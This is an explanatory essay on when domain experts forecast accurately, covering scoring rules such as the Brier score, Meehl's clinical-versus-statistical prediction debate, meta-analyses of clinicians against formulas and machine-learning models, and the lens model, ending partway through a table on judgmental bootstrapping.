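# When Domain Expertise Produces Accurate Forecasts

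## What does it mean to say that an expert forecasts accurately?

Expert forecasting means asking people who know a field what will happen in it. Doctors estimate a patient's chances, parole boards guess who will reoffend, and intelligence analysts judge whether a government will fall. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists and statisticians have checked such forecasts against events and found that their accuracy varies. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in their research review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, that meteorologists' rain probabilities match the frequency of rain almost exactly, while clinical psychologists and political pundits do only marginally better than novices. The same question of accuracy applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence, which have a much shorter record to check.

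People disagree about experts partly because they use the same words differently. "Expert" can describe someone's reputation or their track record. People also assume that someone who can explain a subject can predict it. And calling a forecast "accurate" means little without saying which other forecaster or method it is being compared with.

### Reputation and performance

The usual way to identify an expert is to ask other experts. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* quotes the psychologist James Shanteau's definition of experts as people whose own profession recognises them as able "to perform at the highest level". This works fairly well among firefighters because they see how their colleagues' fires turn out. When they agree that a blaze would have spread less under a different captain, their judgement is based partly on results.

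Larrick and Feiler define expertise as knowledge of a domain, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. The performance must be reproducible because one good call may be luck. An astrologer can reason consistently about the stars and human behaviour and still make predictions that have no relation to what happens, so good reasoning is not enough by itself. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* adds that showing expertise requires a control group of novices. If only experts take a test, nobody can tell from their high scores whether they are skilled or the test was easy.

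An expert's reputation can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Before answering questions in their field, participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, in some workshops after introductions of about a minute each. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, and peers generally gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. However, status did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any of the six groups.

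That result is easy to overstate. The groups had only 13 to 25 members and answered five to ten questions each, so only a strong relationship would have reached significance, and in nine of the twelve correlations higher-status people tended to be more accurate. The questions were also about facts, not future events. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study about the Great Barrier Reef with 76 participants, title, affiliation and age made no clear difference to accuracy, though people with at least one publication were somewhat more realistic about how confident to be in their answers. These results suggest that credentials help somewhat in predicting performance, but far less than the people who hold them and their colleagues believe.

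A *domain expert*, or *specialist*, is best defined as someone with recognised training and experience in the field a question is about, whatever their forecasting record. This leaves open whether experts forecast well, which a definition based on forecasting performance would settle in advance.

### Explaining, controlling, predicting

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated explanation and prediction as the same thing. Later writers pulled them apart, and Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out the statistical reason. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

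expected error = variance of the outcome + bias² + estimation variance

The variance of the outcome is noise that would remain even if the model were right and perfectly estimated. Bias comes from using the wrong model, and estimation variance comes from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain something tries to keep bias low, because the model has to represent the real causes, but a forecaster cares about the total error from all three sources. Suppose six factors drive an outcome, two of them weakly, and there are forty past cases to learn from. The estimates for the two weak factors will be mostly noise, so a model that leaves them out can predict new cases better than the true model.

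Many fields reward explanation and seldom check prediction. Shmueli describes a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals. It found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing. A specialist can have a distinguished career in such a field without anyone scoring their forecasts.

Forecasting also differs from controlling a situation, because a fire captain can correct course as the fire develops, while a forecaster gives a probability and waits for the outcome. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, sort expert tasks into judgment, prediction, teaching and physical performance, and point out that a predictor has to anticipate changes as well as understand the present. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a financial analyst, who can value a company's shares quite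 well from earnings and market conditions but has almost no hope of reliably predicting how the price will change. Both tasks use the same knowledge, but an analyst's success at valuation is poor evidence that they can predict prices.

### Accurate compared with what?

A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right, but it doesn't take a meteorologist to make it. For this reason, the meteorologists' guide *Forecast verification* distinguishes accuracy, meaning closeness to what happened, from *skill*, meaning accuracy relative to some reference forecast. How skillful a forecaster appears therefore depends on which reference is chosen.

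The lowest standard for an expert's forecasts is chance, which means assigning equal probability to every possible answer. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts offered three outcomes per question, so chance there means one third on each. Forecasts can also be compared with a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. Someone who knows that three days in ten are wet can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning without checking that day's weather. Comparing experts with laypeople shows whether training adds anything to what an attentive outsider would guess.

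Two more baselines are simple but often hard to beat. A *no-change forecast* predicts that the current value will persist, and *trend extrapolation* continues the recent rate of change. A fitted formula is a harder standard for the specialist to meet. A statistician uses past cases to estimate how much weight each *cue* (an observable piece of information that may be related to the outcome) deserves, then applies the same weights to every new case.

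Generalists selected for their accuracy are usually the hardest human forecasters for experts to beat. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied a tournament, sponsored by the research arm of US intelligence, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Some participants were consistently better than others. Five university-based research groups competed, and the winning group put its top performers in elite teams each year. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, these superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row, whereas lucky guessers would have drifted back towards the average.

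The order of difficulty is only rough. Laypeople who ignore base rates can do worse than a forecast based on the base rate alone, and for share prices a forecast of no change may be harder to beat than any person's forecast.

The same forecasts can therefore be accurate by one standard and inaccurate by another. Kahneman and Klein note that experienced clinicians may well predict better than novices and still do worse than a linear model, a formula that multiplies each cue by a fixed weight and adds up the results. That would mean the clinicians had learned something but were not getting everything they could out of the information they had. (The studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl began in 1954 address how often this happens.) Kahneman and Klein trace part of the disagreement over expertise to the choice of comparison. Researchers who admire expert intuition compare professionals with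 the best of their colleagues, while researchers who distrust it compare them with a model that makes the best use of the available data. A hospital choosing between a junior and a senior doctor needs to know how experienced clinicians compare with novices, but one that already has a good formula needs to know how they compare with the formula.

Measured accuracy also depends on which questions are asked. In *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions experts would have found dumb, and so excluded the topics on which they had reached a solid consensus and were presumably strongest. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports a related complaint from Caplan, that the answer options help a random guesser because they leave out absurd outcomes such as GDP growth of a million per cent. Leaving out the easy questions does limit what Tetlock's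 results can show about experts' core knowledge, but the results on contested questions still stand, and people usually want forecasts on those questions.

### How to score a forecast

Proportion correct is the simplest measure of accuracy and the easiest to misread. *Forecast verification* gives an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts in which 304 of 365, or 83%, are right. But it rained on only 105 days, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. The rarer an event is, the higher the proportion correct from always forecasting that it won't happen.

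*Correlation with the outcome* measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant error does not affect it, so temperature forecasts that are all exactly five degrees too high correlate perfectly with the actual temperatures.

Probability forecasts are also judged on *calibration* and *discrimination*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events rated at 80% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who forecasts the correct base rate every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Knowing a subject does not guarantee good calibration. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information technology experts estimated quantities in their own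 field more accurately than students did, but also gave narrower ranges. Both groups' 90% ranges contained the true value less than half the time.

The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

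Brier scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Suppose an expert gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six occur. Each event that occurs adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each that does not adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.80, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.28. The table compares this score with those from three other ways of forecasting the same events.

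| Forecasts for the ten events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% every time (the expert) | 0.28 |
| 50% every time (the coin-flipper) | 0.25 |
| 60% every time (the base rate) | 0.24 |
| 80% for five events, of which four occur; 40% for five, of which two occur | 0.20 |

The expert correctly thought that most of the events would happen, but still scored worse than someone who gave every event a 50% chance, entirely because the expert was overconfident. Under the Brier score, one wrong forecast made at 80% adds as much penalty as sixteen correct ones.

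In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals calibration error, minus a credit for sorting events into more and less likely groups, plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. Here the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every forecaster. The expert adds 0.04 of calibration error and gets no credit for sorting because all ten forecasts were the same. The forecaster in the last row has no calibration error and gets a credit of 0.04. If that forecaster raised every probability by twenty points, to 100% and 60%, the correlation with the outcome would stay at about 0.41, but the score would worsen to 0.24, the same as forecasting the base rate every time.

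The forecaster who said 60% had the benefit of hindsight, because in practice people must estimate a base rate from earlier cases. Ten events is also a very small sample. If a seventh event had occurred, the expert would have scored 0.22 and beaten the coin-flipper. About one time in eight, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% for each of ten events will see six or fewer of them happen.

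Published Brier scores also come on two scales. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain. For a question with two outcomes, this doubles the score and makes 2 the worst possible score. Mellers and colleagues use this version, so on their scale a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. On either scale, forecasters can score well on rare events without skill. If something happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% will score about 0.05 on the 0–1 scale without being able to tell one case from another. A Brier score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without a reference forecast to compare it with.

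### Where an advantage could come from

If a specialist forecasts more accurately than some comparator, the advantage could come from knowledge of which cues matter, skill in combining them, or access to information that others lack.

An example from Mellers and colleagues shows the difference. In 2011 forecasters had to say whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September. A newspaper reader might see that a majority favoured recognition and conclude that it was imminent. Someone with knowledge of cues would also know that the permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote. Combination means turning the majority, the scope for delay and the few weeks remaining into a probability, and a person who knows every relevant fact about the United Nations can still do it badly. A diplomat who had heard privately that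 a delegation planned to stall would have had access to information that the public lacked.

An expert's possible advantages fail in different ways. An outsider can read a list of the right cues in an afternoon, and knowing them is then no longer an advantage. If a formula predicts better than a specialist from the same cues, the specialist is combining them less well. Private information loses its value once it is public, which happens fast in a competitive market. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict how well a stock will do, the price would already reflect it. A trader may therefore know all the right cues and weigh them sensibly but gain no advantage, because the other traders do the same.

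## Do specialists predict better than simple formulas?

A psychiatrist can predict the result of a patient's treatment in two ways. One is to read the patient's file, perhaps discuss it with colleagues, and come to a view. Researchers call this *clinical judgment*, and use the term for anyone who combines information about a case in their head, including lawyers and recruiters. The other is *mechanical* or *actuarial* prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the information and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The rule can be as simple as counting the favourable facts.

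Meehl compared specialists' judgment with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and people have argued about the result ever since. The dispute is about how to combine information of any kind. A doctor can interpret a test score informally, and a formula can include a nurse's remark that a patient seems withdrawn. Grove and Meehl point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that some critics thought Meehl was defending tests against interviews, which is a separate question.

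### The studies Meehl found

By 1954 about twenty studies had compared the two methods. In the oldest, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as age, type of offence and number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting which men would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting which would fail. They also gave no prediction for a sizeable share of the men, while the count covered everyone.

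Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women, but for men the equation explained eight percentage points more of the variation in grades.

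The most lopsided result came from a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Phyllis Wittman scored patients on thirty items, including some of the psychiatrists' own impressions, and weighted the items by judgment, drawing on earlier research. Her scale correctly predicted 90% of remissions, while the psychiatric staff predicted 52%. Across all 343 patients and five grades of outcome, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%, based on figures reproduced by Grove and Meehl. The hospital's therapy staff also judged how well each patient had done, which Grove and Meehl think probably made the psychiatrists look more accurate.

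The clinicians did not clearly beat the formulas in any of the twenty studies. Meehl originally counted one study in their favor, but its test statistics turned out to be inflated, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie.

These comparisons are meaningful only if both methods predict the same cases, as the example of the Illinois psychiatrists shows. If forecasters can skip people they find hard to assess, their success rate will look better than that of a formula that must predict for everyone.

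### What 136 studies add

Meehl's book prompted many new comparisons, which William Grove later collected. To qualify, a study had to be in English, date from the 1920s or later, concern health or human behaviour, and report how accurate at least one human and one mechanical prediction had been for the same people. The clinicians also had to have all the information that went into the formula, so the formula could not win because of better information. In most studies the clinicians had more information, which might explain any wins they had.

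Grove found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. For each study he took the median difference between the two methods, and he counted the study as a tie if that difference was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinician. The full report, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, gives these counts as 63, 65 and 8, and puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

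Nearly half the studies are ties. A clinician could fairly say that judgment did as well as the formula in those settings, though the definition of a tie is broad enough to include a formula that gets 58% right against a clinician's 50%. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But that argument depends on the formula's price. Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test, which most clinicians they had watched could do in 10 to 40 minutes. At the $30 an hour they assume for clinicians' pay, the clinician would be cheaper.

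Grove hoped to find a kind of prediction that people do better among the eight exceptions, but did not. The eight studies came from different fields, involved different professions and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of sampling error and the extra information that clinicians often had. That is plausible, since some small studies will favor clinicians by chance, but it is an explanation after the fact, and eight studies are too few to rule out a real exception in a narrow area.

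Experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against the formula. Clinical interviews seem to have hurt, because in the full report clinicians did worse relative to the formula when their information included one. This is hard to reconcile with the common belief that meeting someone is the best way to judge them.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a similar meta-analysis of 67 studies in 2006. In their strictest sample, of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods had a 13% advantage in accuracy. The gap varied with the type of prediction and the information available, and was 17% for violent or criminal behaviour, according to a Palo Alto University review of violence risk assessment. These average advantages are modest, and the two meta-analyses are not independent because they draw on many of the same studies.

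### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities know the job or course they are selecting people for, which might seem to give them an advantage over clinicians. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which assessors and a formula used the same or very similar information. It excluded formulas whose inputs researchers had picked after seeing which ones worked. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

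| Outcome | Formula | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounted for about 19% of the variation in workers' job performance and the assessors' judgments for about 8%, so both left most of it unexplained.

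The formulas' accuracy figures need some discounting because weights fitted to one group of applicants predict less well for the next. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. Under the harsher correction, the formula and the assessors predicted two of the five outcomes equally well, and the formula still predicted the other three better.

Before those corrections, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. With so few students, that result may be a fluke. The study also accounts for much of the near tie in the table's last row, where the human average comes from only 161 students.

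### Lawyers against a model of the Supreme Court

Legal experts have more reason than recruiters to distrust formulas, because each case that reaches the US Supreme Court raises its own point of law. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, tested whether that distrust was justified, using the cases argued in the term that began in October 2002. They recruited 83 experts, 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight of the experts had clerked for a justice. Each predicted one or more cases in their own specialty before oral argument and could consult any source.

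The model used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party was appealing, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The researchers built *classification trees*, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree for divided cases predicted, without further questions, that she would vote to reverse. It made this prediction for both University of Michigan affirmative action cases, which had the same six facts, and was wrong about the law school case and right about the undergraduate one.

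The model predicted 75.0% of the 68 outcomes correctly, while the experts got 59.1% of their 171 predictions right. But the experts were slightly better at predicting the votes of individual justices, with 67.9% correct against the model's 66.7%. Both results can be true because the justices in the ideological centre decide the outcome when the court is divided. The experts predicted the most liberal and most conservative justices well but did worst on O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote.

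There are reasons to be cautious about the sixteen-point gap. Martin and colleagues treat the 171 predictions as independent in their main test, although two or three experts often predicted the same case and could easily have shared a mistake. When they take the majority view on each case, the experts are right in 40, wrong in 21 and evenly split in 7. If the experts had broken those ties with their usual success rate, they would have reached 64.7%, and the remaining gap could easily arise by chance in 68 cases. The Court also usually reverses well over half of the decisions it reviews, which made it easy for both sides to do better than chance. A forecaster who predicted "reverse" every time might have outscored the experts too.

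The experts did predict significantly better than the model in cases about judicial power, which mostly concern narrow points of procedure. In one, about whether a worker's claim could move from a state court to a federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues suggest that such cases depend on statutory wording and precedent, which lawyers read and the model did not use. There were only eight such cases, so the result is worth investigating further but is weak evidence.

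### Doctors at the bedside

The strongest evidence against the view that formulas generally predict better than specialists comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers formulas that help doctors decide whether a patient has a condition such as a blood clot, a broken ankle or appendicitis. It includes 31 studies in which doctors and a formula assessed the same patients, with 46 comparisons between them. It compares how many patients each method cleared as free of disease, and how many of those patients were actually ill, rather than using a single accuracy figure.

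In 36 of the 46 comparisons, doctors and the formula missed a similar proportion of illnesses, though the formula cleared more patients in nine of these. The formula missed a larger proportion in eight comparisons and a smaller proportion in only two, and in those two it raised more false alarms.

Two of the studies of blood clots in the lung help explain these numbers. Among 7,940 emergency patients, doctors cleared 68% and were wrong about 3.1% of those, while a formula called the Wells score cleared 69% and was wrong about 3.2%. In the other study, of 8,138 patients, a stricter rule was wrong about 1.3% of the patients it cleared, compared with 3.0% for doctors, but it cleared 24% of patients while doctors cleared 67%. The rule was more cautious but not necessarily better informed, and a hospital could have made its doctors more cautious by telling them to order more scans. Sanders and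 colleagues think different thresholds for clearing patients probably explain most of the differences they found.

Most of the studies had design weaknesses, but the most common one would have favoured the formula, so bias doesn't explain the formulas' poor results. A better explanation is that the doctors were already working in a partly mechanical way. In most of the comparisons, they had to record a set list of symptoms and signs before giving their opinion, so they were unlikely to overlook a cue. And the Wells score includes the doctor's own view of whether another diagnosis is more likely. Diagnosis also concerns the patient's present state rather than the future.

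However, doctors have also beaten formulas at predicting the future. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combines twelve studies comparing doctors with scoring systems during a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The doctors were better at separating patients who would die from those who would survive. Their diagnostic odds ratio, a standard measure of accuracy, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). Neither method was accurate enough to be much help in deciding treatment on the first day. Intensive care doctors also influence the outcomes they predict, since they may stop treating a patient they expect to die, which would make their forecasts look better than they were. Even so, twelve studies favoring doctors on one well-defined task are harder to dismiss as chance than eight scattered ones.

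### Are the old studies out of date?

Much of the evidence for formulas is old, and some of it is poor. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews of tools for predicting reoffending. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological problems. Many used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinicians' predictions. A judge may release someone for reasons other than a low risk of reoffending, so this comparison is unfair to the judge.

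The same group then did a more rigorous review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). They registered their plan in advance and included only studies that compared the two methods directly. They found 31 such studies, with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general reoffending better than unstructured judgment did, even after the researchers allowed for weak study designs. This supports Meehl's conclusion, at least for this kind of prediction.

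Clinicians who follow a set list of factors and then make their own judgment are harder for a formula to beat. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (2025) pools 28 studies of tools for spotting children at risk, and the tools that leave the final judgment to the professional did better than the purely actuarial ones. But this compares different tools used on different children, which Grove's rules were meant to exclude, so the actuarial tools may have had harder cases.

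A formula can predict better than a clinician and still predict poorly. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) warns that calling modern risk tools better than practitioners' judgment is an oversimplification that makes the tools sound more accurate than they are. Suicide is the extreme case. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (2021) cites a review of 17 models that classified patients well overall but had almost no accuracy in predicting actual suicides. Suicide is rare, which makes it hard for either a formula or a clinician to predict without many false warnings. Suppose that 10 patients in 10,000 will die by suicide, and that a formula flags 8 of them along with 10% of everyone else. It will flag 1,007 people, and 999 of those warnings will be false.

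### Machine learning against clinicians

A machine-learning model is also a mechanical predictor. Training on past cases determines which cues it uses and how it combines them, but the trained model normally treats identical cases identically. Recent comparisons with doctors have had much the same results as Grove's 136 studies, with the model either predicting more accurately or doing about as well.

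In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025), psychiatrists and a model did about equally well at predicting whether patients' symptoms would go into remission. The psychiatrists had an average AUC of 0.58 and the model had 0.59. AUC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen patient who goes into remission above one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. Both had a Brier score of 0.28, where lower is better, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every patient a 50% chance of remission. Psychiatrists with an average of fifteen years' experience did no better than trainees with four.

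*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, a live trial from 2025, tested a model against haematologists at predicting whether a genetic test would find a harmful mutation. The model had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the haematologists who had ordered the tests and 0.72 for others who had not. With margins of error of about 0.1 either way, these differences were too small to show which predicted better. But the model had only the structured parts of the medical record, while the haematologists had clinical notes, imaging reports and, if they had ordered the test, direct contact with the patient.

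Elsewhere, a model has clearly predicted better than specialists. *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026) reports that a model scored 79 out of 100 at predicting which very small newborns would fail to grow properly, while clinicians had a median score of 52 and a best score of 60.

Comparing a model with doctors on accuracy can mislead when most patients have the same outcome. In *Multimodal deep learning model for prediction of prognosis* (2025), a model correctly predicted the outcomes of 89% of 106 patients with inflammation of the brain or spinal cord. Four doctors' accuracy ranged from 67% for a radiologist to 83% for a senior neurologist, who was right about six fewer patients than the model. The published figures imply that 83 of the 106 patients had the same outcome, so predicting that outcome for everyone would have been 78%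 accurate, better than three of the four doctors.

More complex formulas are not always better than simple ones. In one comparison included in *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2026), a review of work on chronic kidney disease, a standard equation estimated how well the kidneys filter blood to within 30% of the true value for 74% of patients. A machine-learning model did so for 59%. Many areas still have little evidence comparing specialists with formulas. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) found only two studies that had tested models and clinicians on the same patients.

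### What it takes to build a formula

Clinicians often reply that they have no formula for the decision in front of them. Grove and Meehl accept that clinicians can't use a formula they don't have, but deny that its absence counts in favour of judgment. They also think people give up too early, since a clinic already makes predictions every day, and a clerk could record them and count how many were right over a few hundred cases.

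The Supreme Court study met the conditions a formula needs. Any two people would record the outcome, affirm or reverse, in the same way. The researchers could code the same six facts for all 628 earlier cases, and for each new case before oral argument. The same nine justices had decided all the earlier cases, so there was reason to expect old patterns to continue. If any of these conditions were missing, the model would be weaker or impossible to build. Lawyers often care more about the legal principle a ruling lays down than about who wins, but Martin and colleagues could have predicted principles only if someone had first devised a reliable way to code them.

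A formula can be built even when there are few past cases. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research, or asking several experts to set them and then applying those weights to everyone. Giving every cue equal weight often works nearly as well. In these versions, experts still choose which cues matter, as they did for Burgess in 1928, but they no longer combine them case by case.

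There is more disagreement about whether a formula will work in a new place. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula that beats clinicians by a wide margin in several clinics would have to lose a great deal of accuracy to do worse than them in the next one, and that the clinicians' own habits may not transfer either. Their argument is reasonable, but researchers seldom check it. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, note that studies of psychiatric treatment rarely test a model outside the setting where it was developed.

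A similar worry is that a formula may become outdated as conditions change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that what makes a good manager has stayed much the same for decades, and that a linear formula still predicts well with somewhat wrong weights, so long as no cue switches from a good sign to a bad one. They know of no such switch in the research on hiring. Their reply is convincing for hiring, but it depends on that record of stability. In a field where a cue's meaning can change within a few years, an old formula could do harm.

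The oldest objection to formulas is that statistics describe groups and each person is unique. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver holding one bullet or one holding five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he will play only once. They concede that choosing the right group is difficult, because the same patient belongs to many groups with different recovery rates. With thousands of parolees or hundreds of court cases, researchers can test which grouping predicts best. For a question such as whether a particular government will fall this year, there may be a dozen comparable cases and no agreement on which they are. A forecaster can still start from a rough base rate or a no-change forecast, but there are too few cases to fit a formula for how far to move from it.

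## Why do simple formulas do so well?

When a formula and a specialist see the same information, the formula has two possible advantages. It may weight the cues better, and it applies its weights the same way every time. Psychologists separate the two with the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. Brunswik pictured people viewing the world through a lens of cues. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of someone predicting the weather from only imperfect cues, such as today's temperature and rainfall.

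### The lens model equation

Suppose a doctor has predicted how well several hundred patients will recover, and the hospital now knows how they did. A statistician can fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the patients' recovery and one that predicts what the doctor will say. In 1964 the psychologist Ledyard Tucker showed that the doctor's accuracy, meaning the correlation between predictions and outcomes, depends on four numbers:

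accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- **Re** is how predictable the outcome is from the cues. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula's predictions.
- **Rs** is how consistently the doctor uses the cues. It is the correlation between the doctor's predictions and those of the formula that imitates the doctor.
- **G** is how well the doctor's weights match the right ones. It is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions.
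- **C** is the doctor's valid knowledge that the linear formulas miss. It is positive if patients tend to do better than the best formula predicts when the doctor is more hopeful than the imitation.

A low Rs can mean that a judge is inconsistent, or that the judge consistently follows a rule too complicated for a linear formula to reproduce. But Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, notes that for many clinical tasks a linear formula predicts a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own repeated answers agree with each other. This suggests that inconsistency is the main reason Rs falls below 1.

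If Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is 0, the doctor's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A formula that imitates the doctor has the same weights, so G is still 0.9, but it applies them with perfect consistency, so Rs rises to 1 and accuracy rises to 0.72. A formula with the best possible weights would reach 0.80. In this example, inconsistency lowers the doctor's accuracy by 0.22 and imperfect weights lower it by another 0.08.

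To beat the imitation, the doctor would need valid knowledge that contributed more than 0.22. The two square roots are 0.6 and 0.71, so C would have to exceed about 0.50. That correlation would be hard to reach because C covers everything in the doctor's judgments that the imitation leaves out, including the effects of tiredness and distraction. The rest would have to be very well informed to make up for them.

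### Copying the judge

In *judgmental bootstrapping*, researchers fit a formula to someone's judgments and use it in that person's place. They can build the formula without knowing any outcomes. In Goldberg's example, a suicide prevention centre seldom learns what happened to its callers, but it can record how a psychologist rated each of them.

Testing the idea requires outcomes, so Goldberg used 861 psychiatric patients with clear diagnoses. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the patients' scores on the eleven scales of a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Clinicians generally believed this distinction depended on the pattern of scores, so a formula that merely added them up should have done badly. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the formula matched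 the diagnoses better than the clinician did, and the other four clinicians were ahead by 0.01 at most. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of them still beat their clinicians.

The gains were small, though. The average clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the average copy's. The typical clinician had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. Because the questionnaire predicted the diagnosis so weakly, a C of about 0.13 would have let the typical clinician match the copy.

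The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, higher than that of a formula copying a typical clinician. The average is also more consistent than the individual clinicians, because their lapses tend to cancel out. A formula copying the averaged ratings did slightly worse than the ratings themselves, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

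The best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses scored 0.46, which was 0.18 higher than the clinicians scored. Copying the clinicians closed only 0.03 of that gap. Most of the remaining gap came from the weights the clinicians used.

### Do the weights matter?

Copies might work because they keep an expert's good sense and drop the lapses. If so, an expert's weights should predict better than random ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test that Dawes ran with Bernard Corrigan. For each of five studies, they built 10,000 formulas in which every cue counted in the right direction but the size of its weight was random. The table gives the correlations with the outcome. The last column shows how well weights fitted to some of the cases predicted the others.

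| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois students as judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon students as judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
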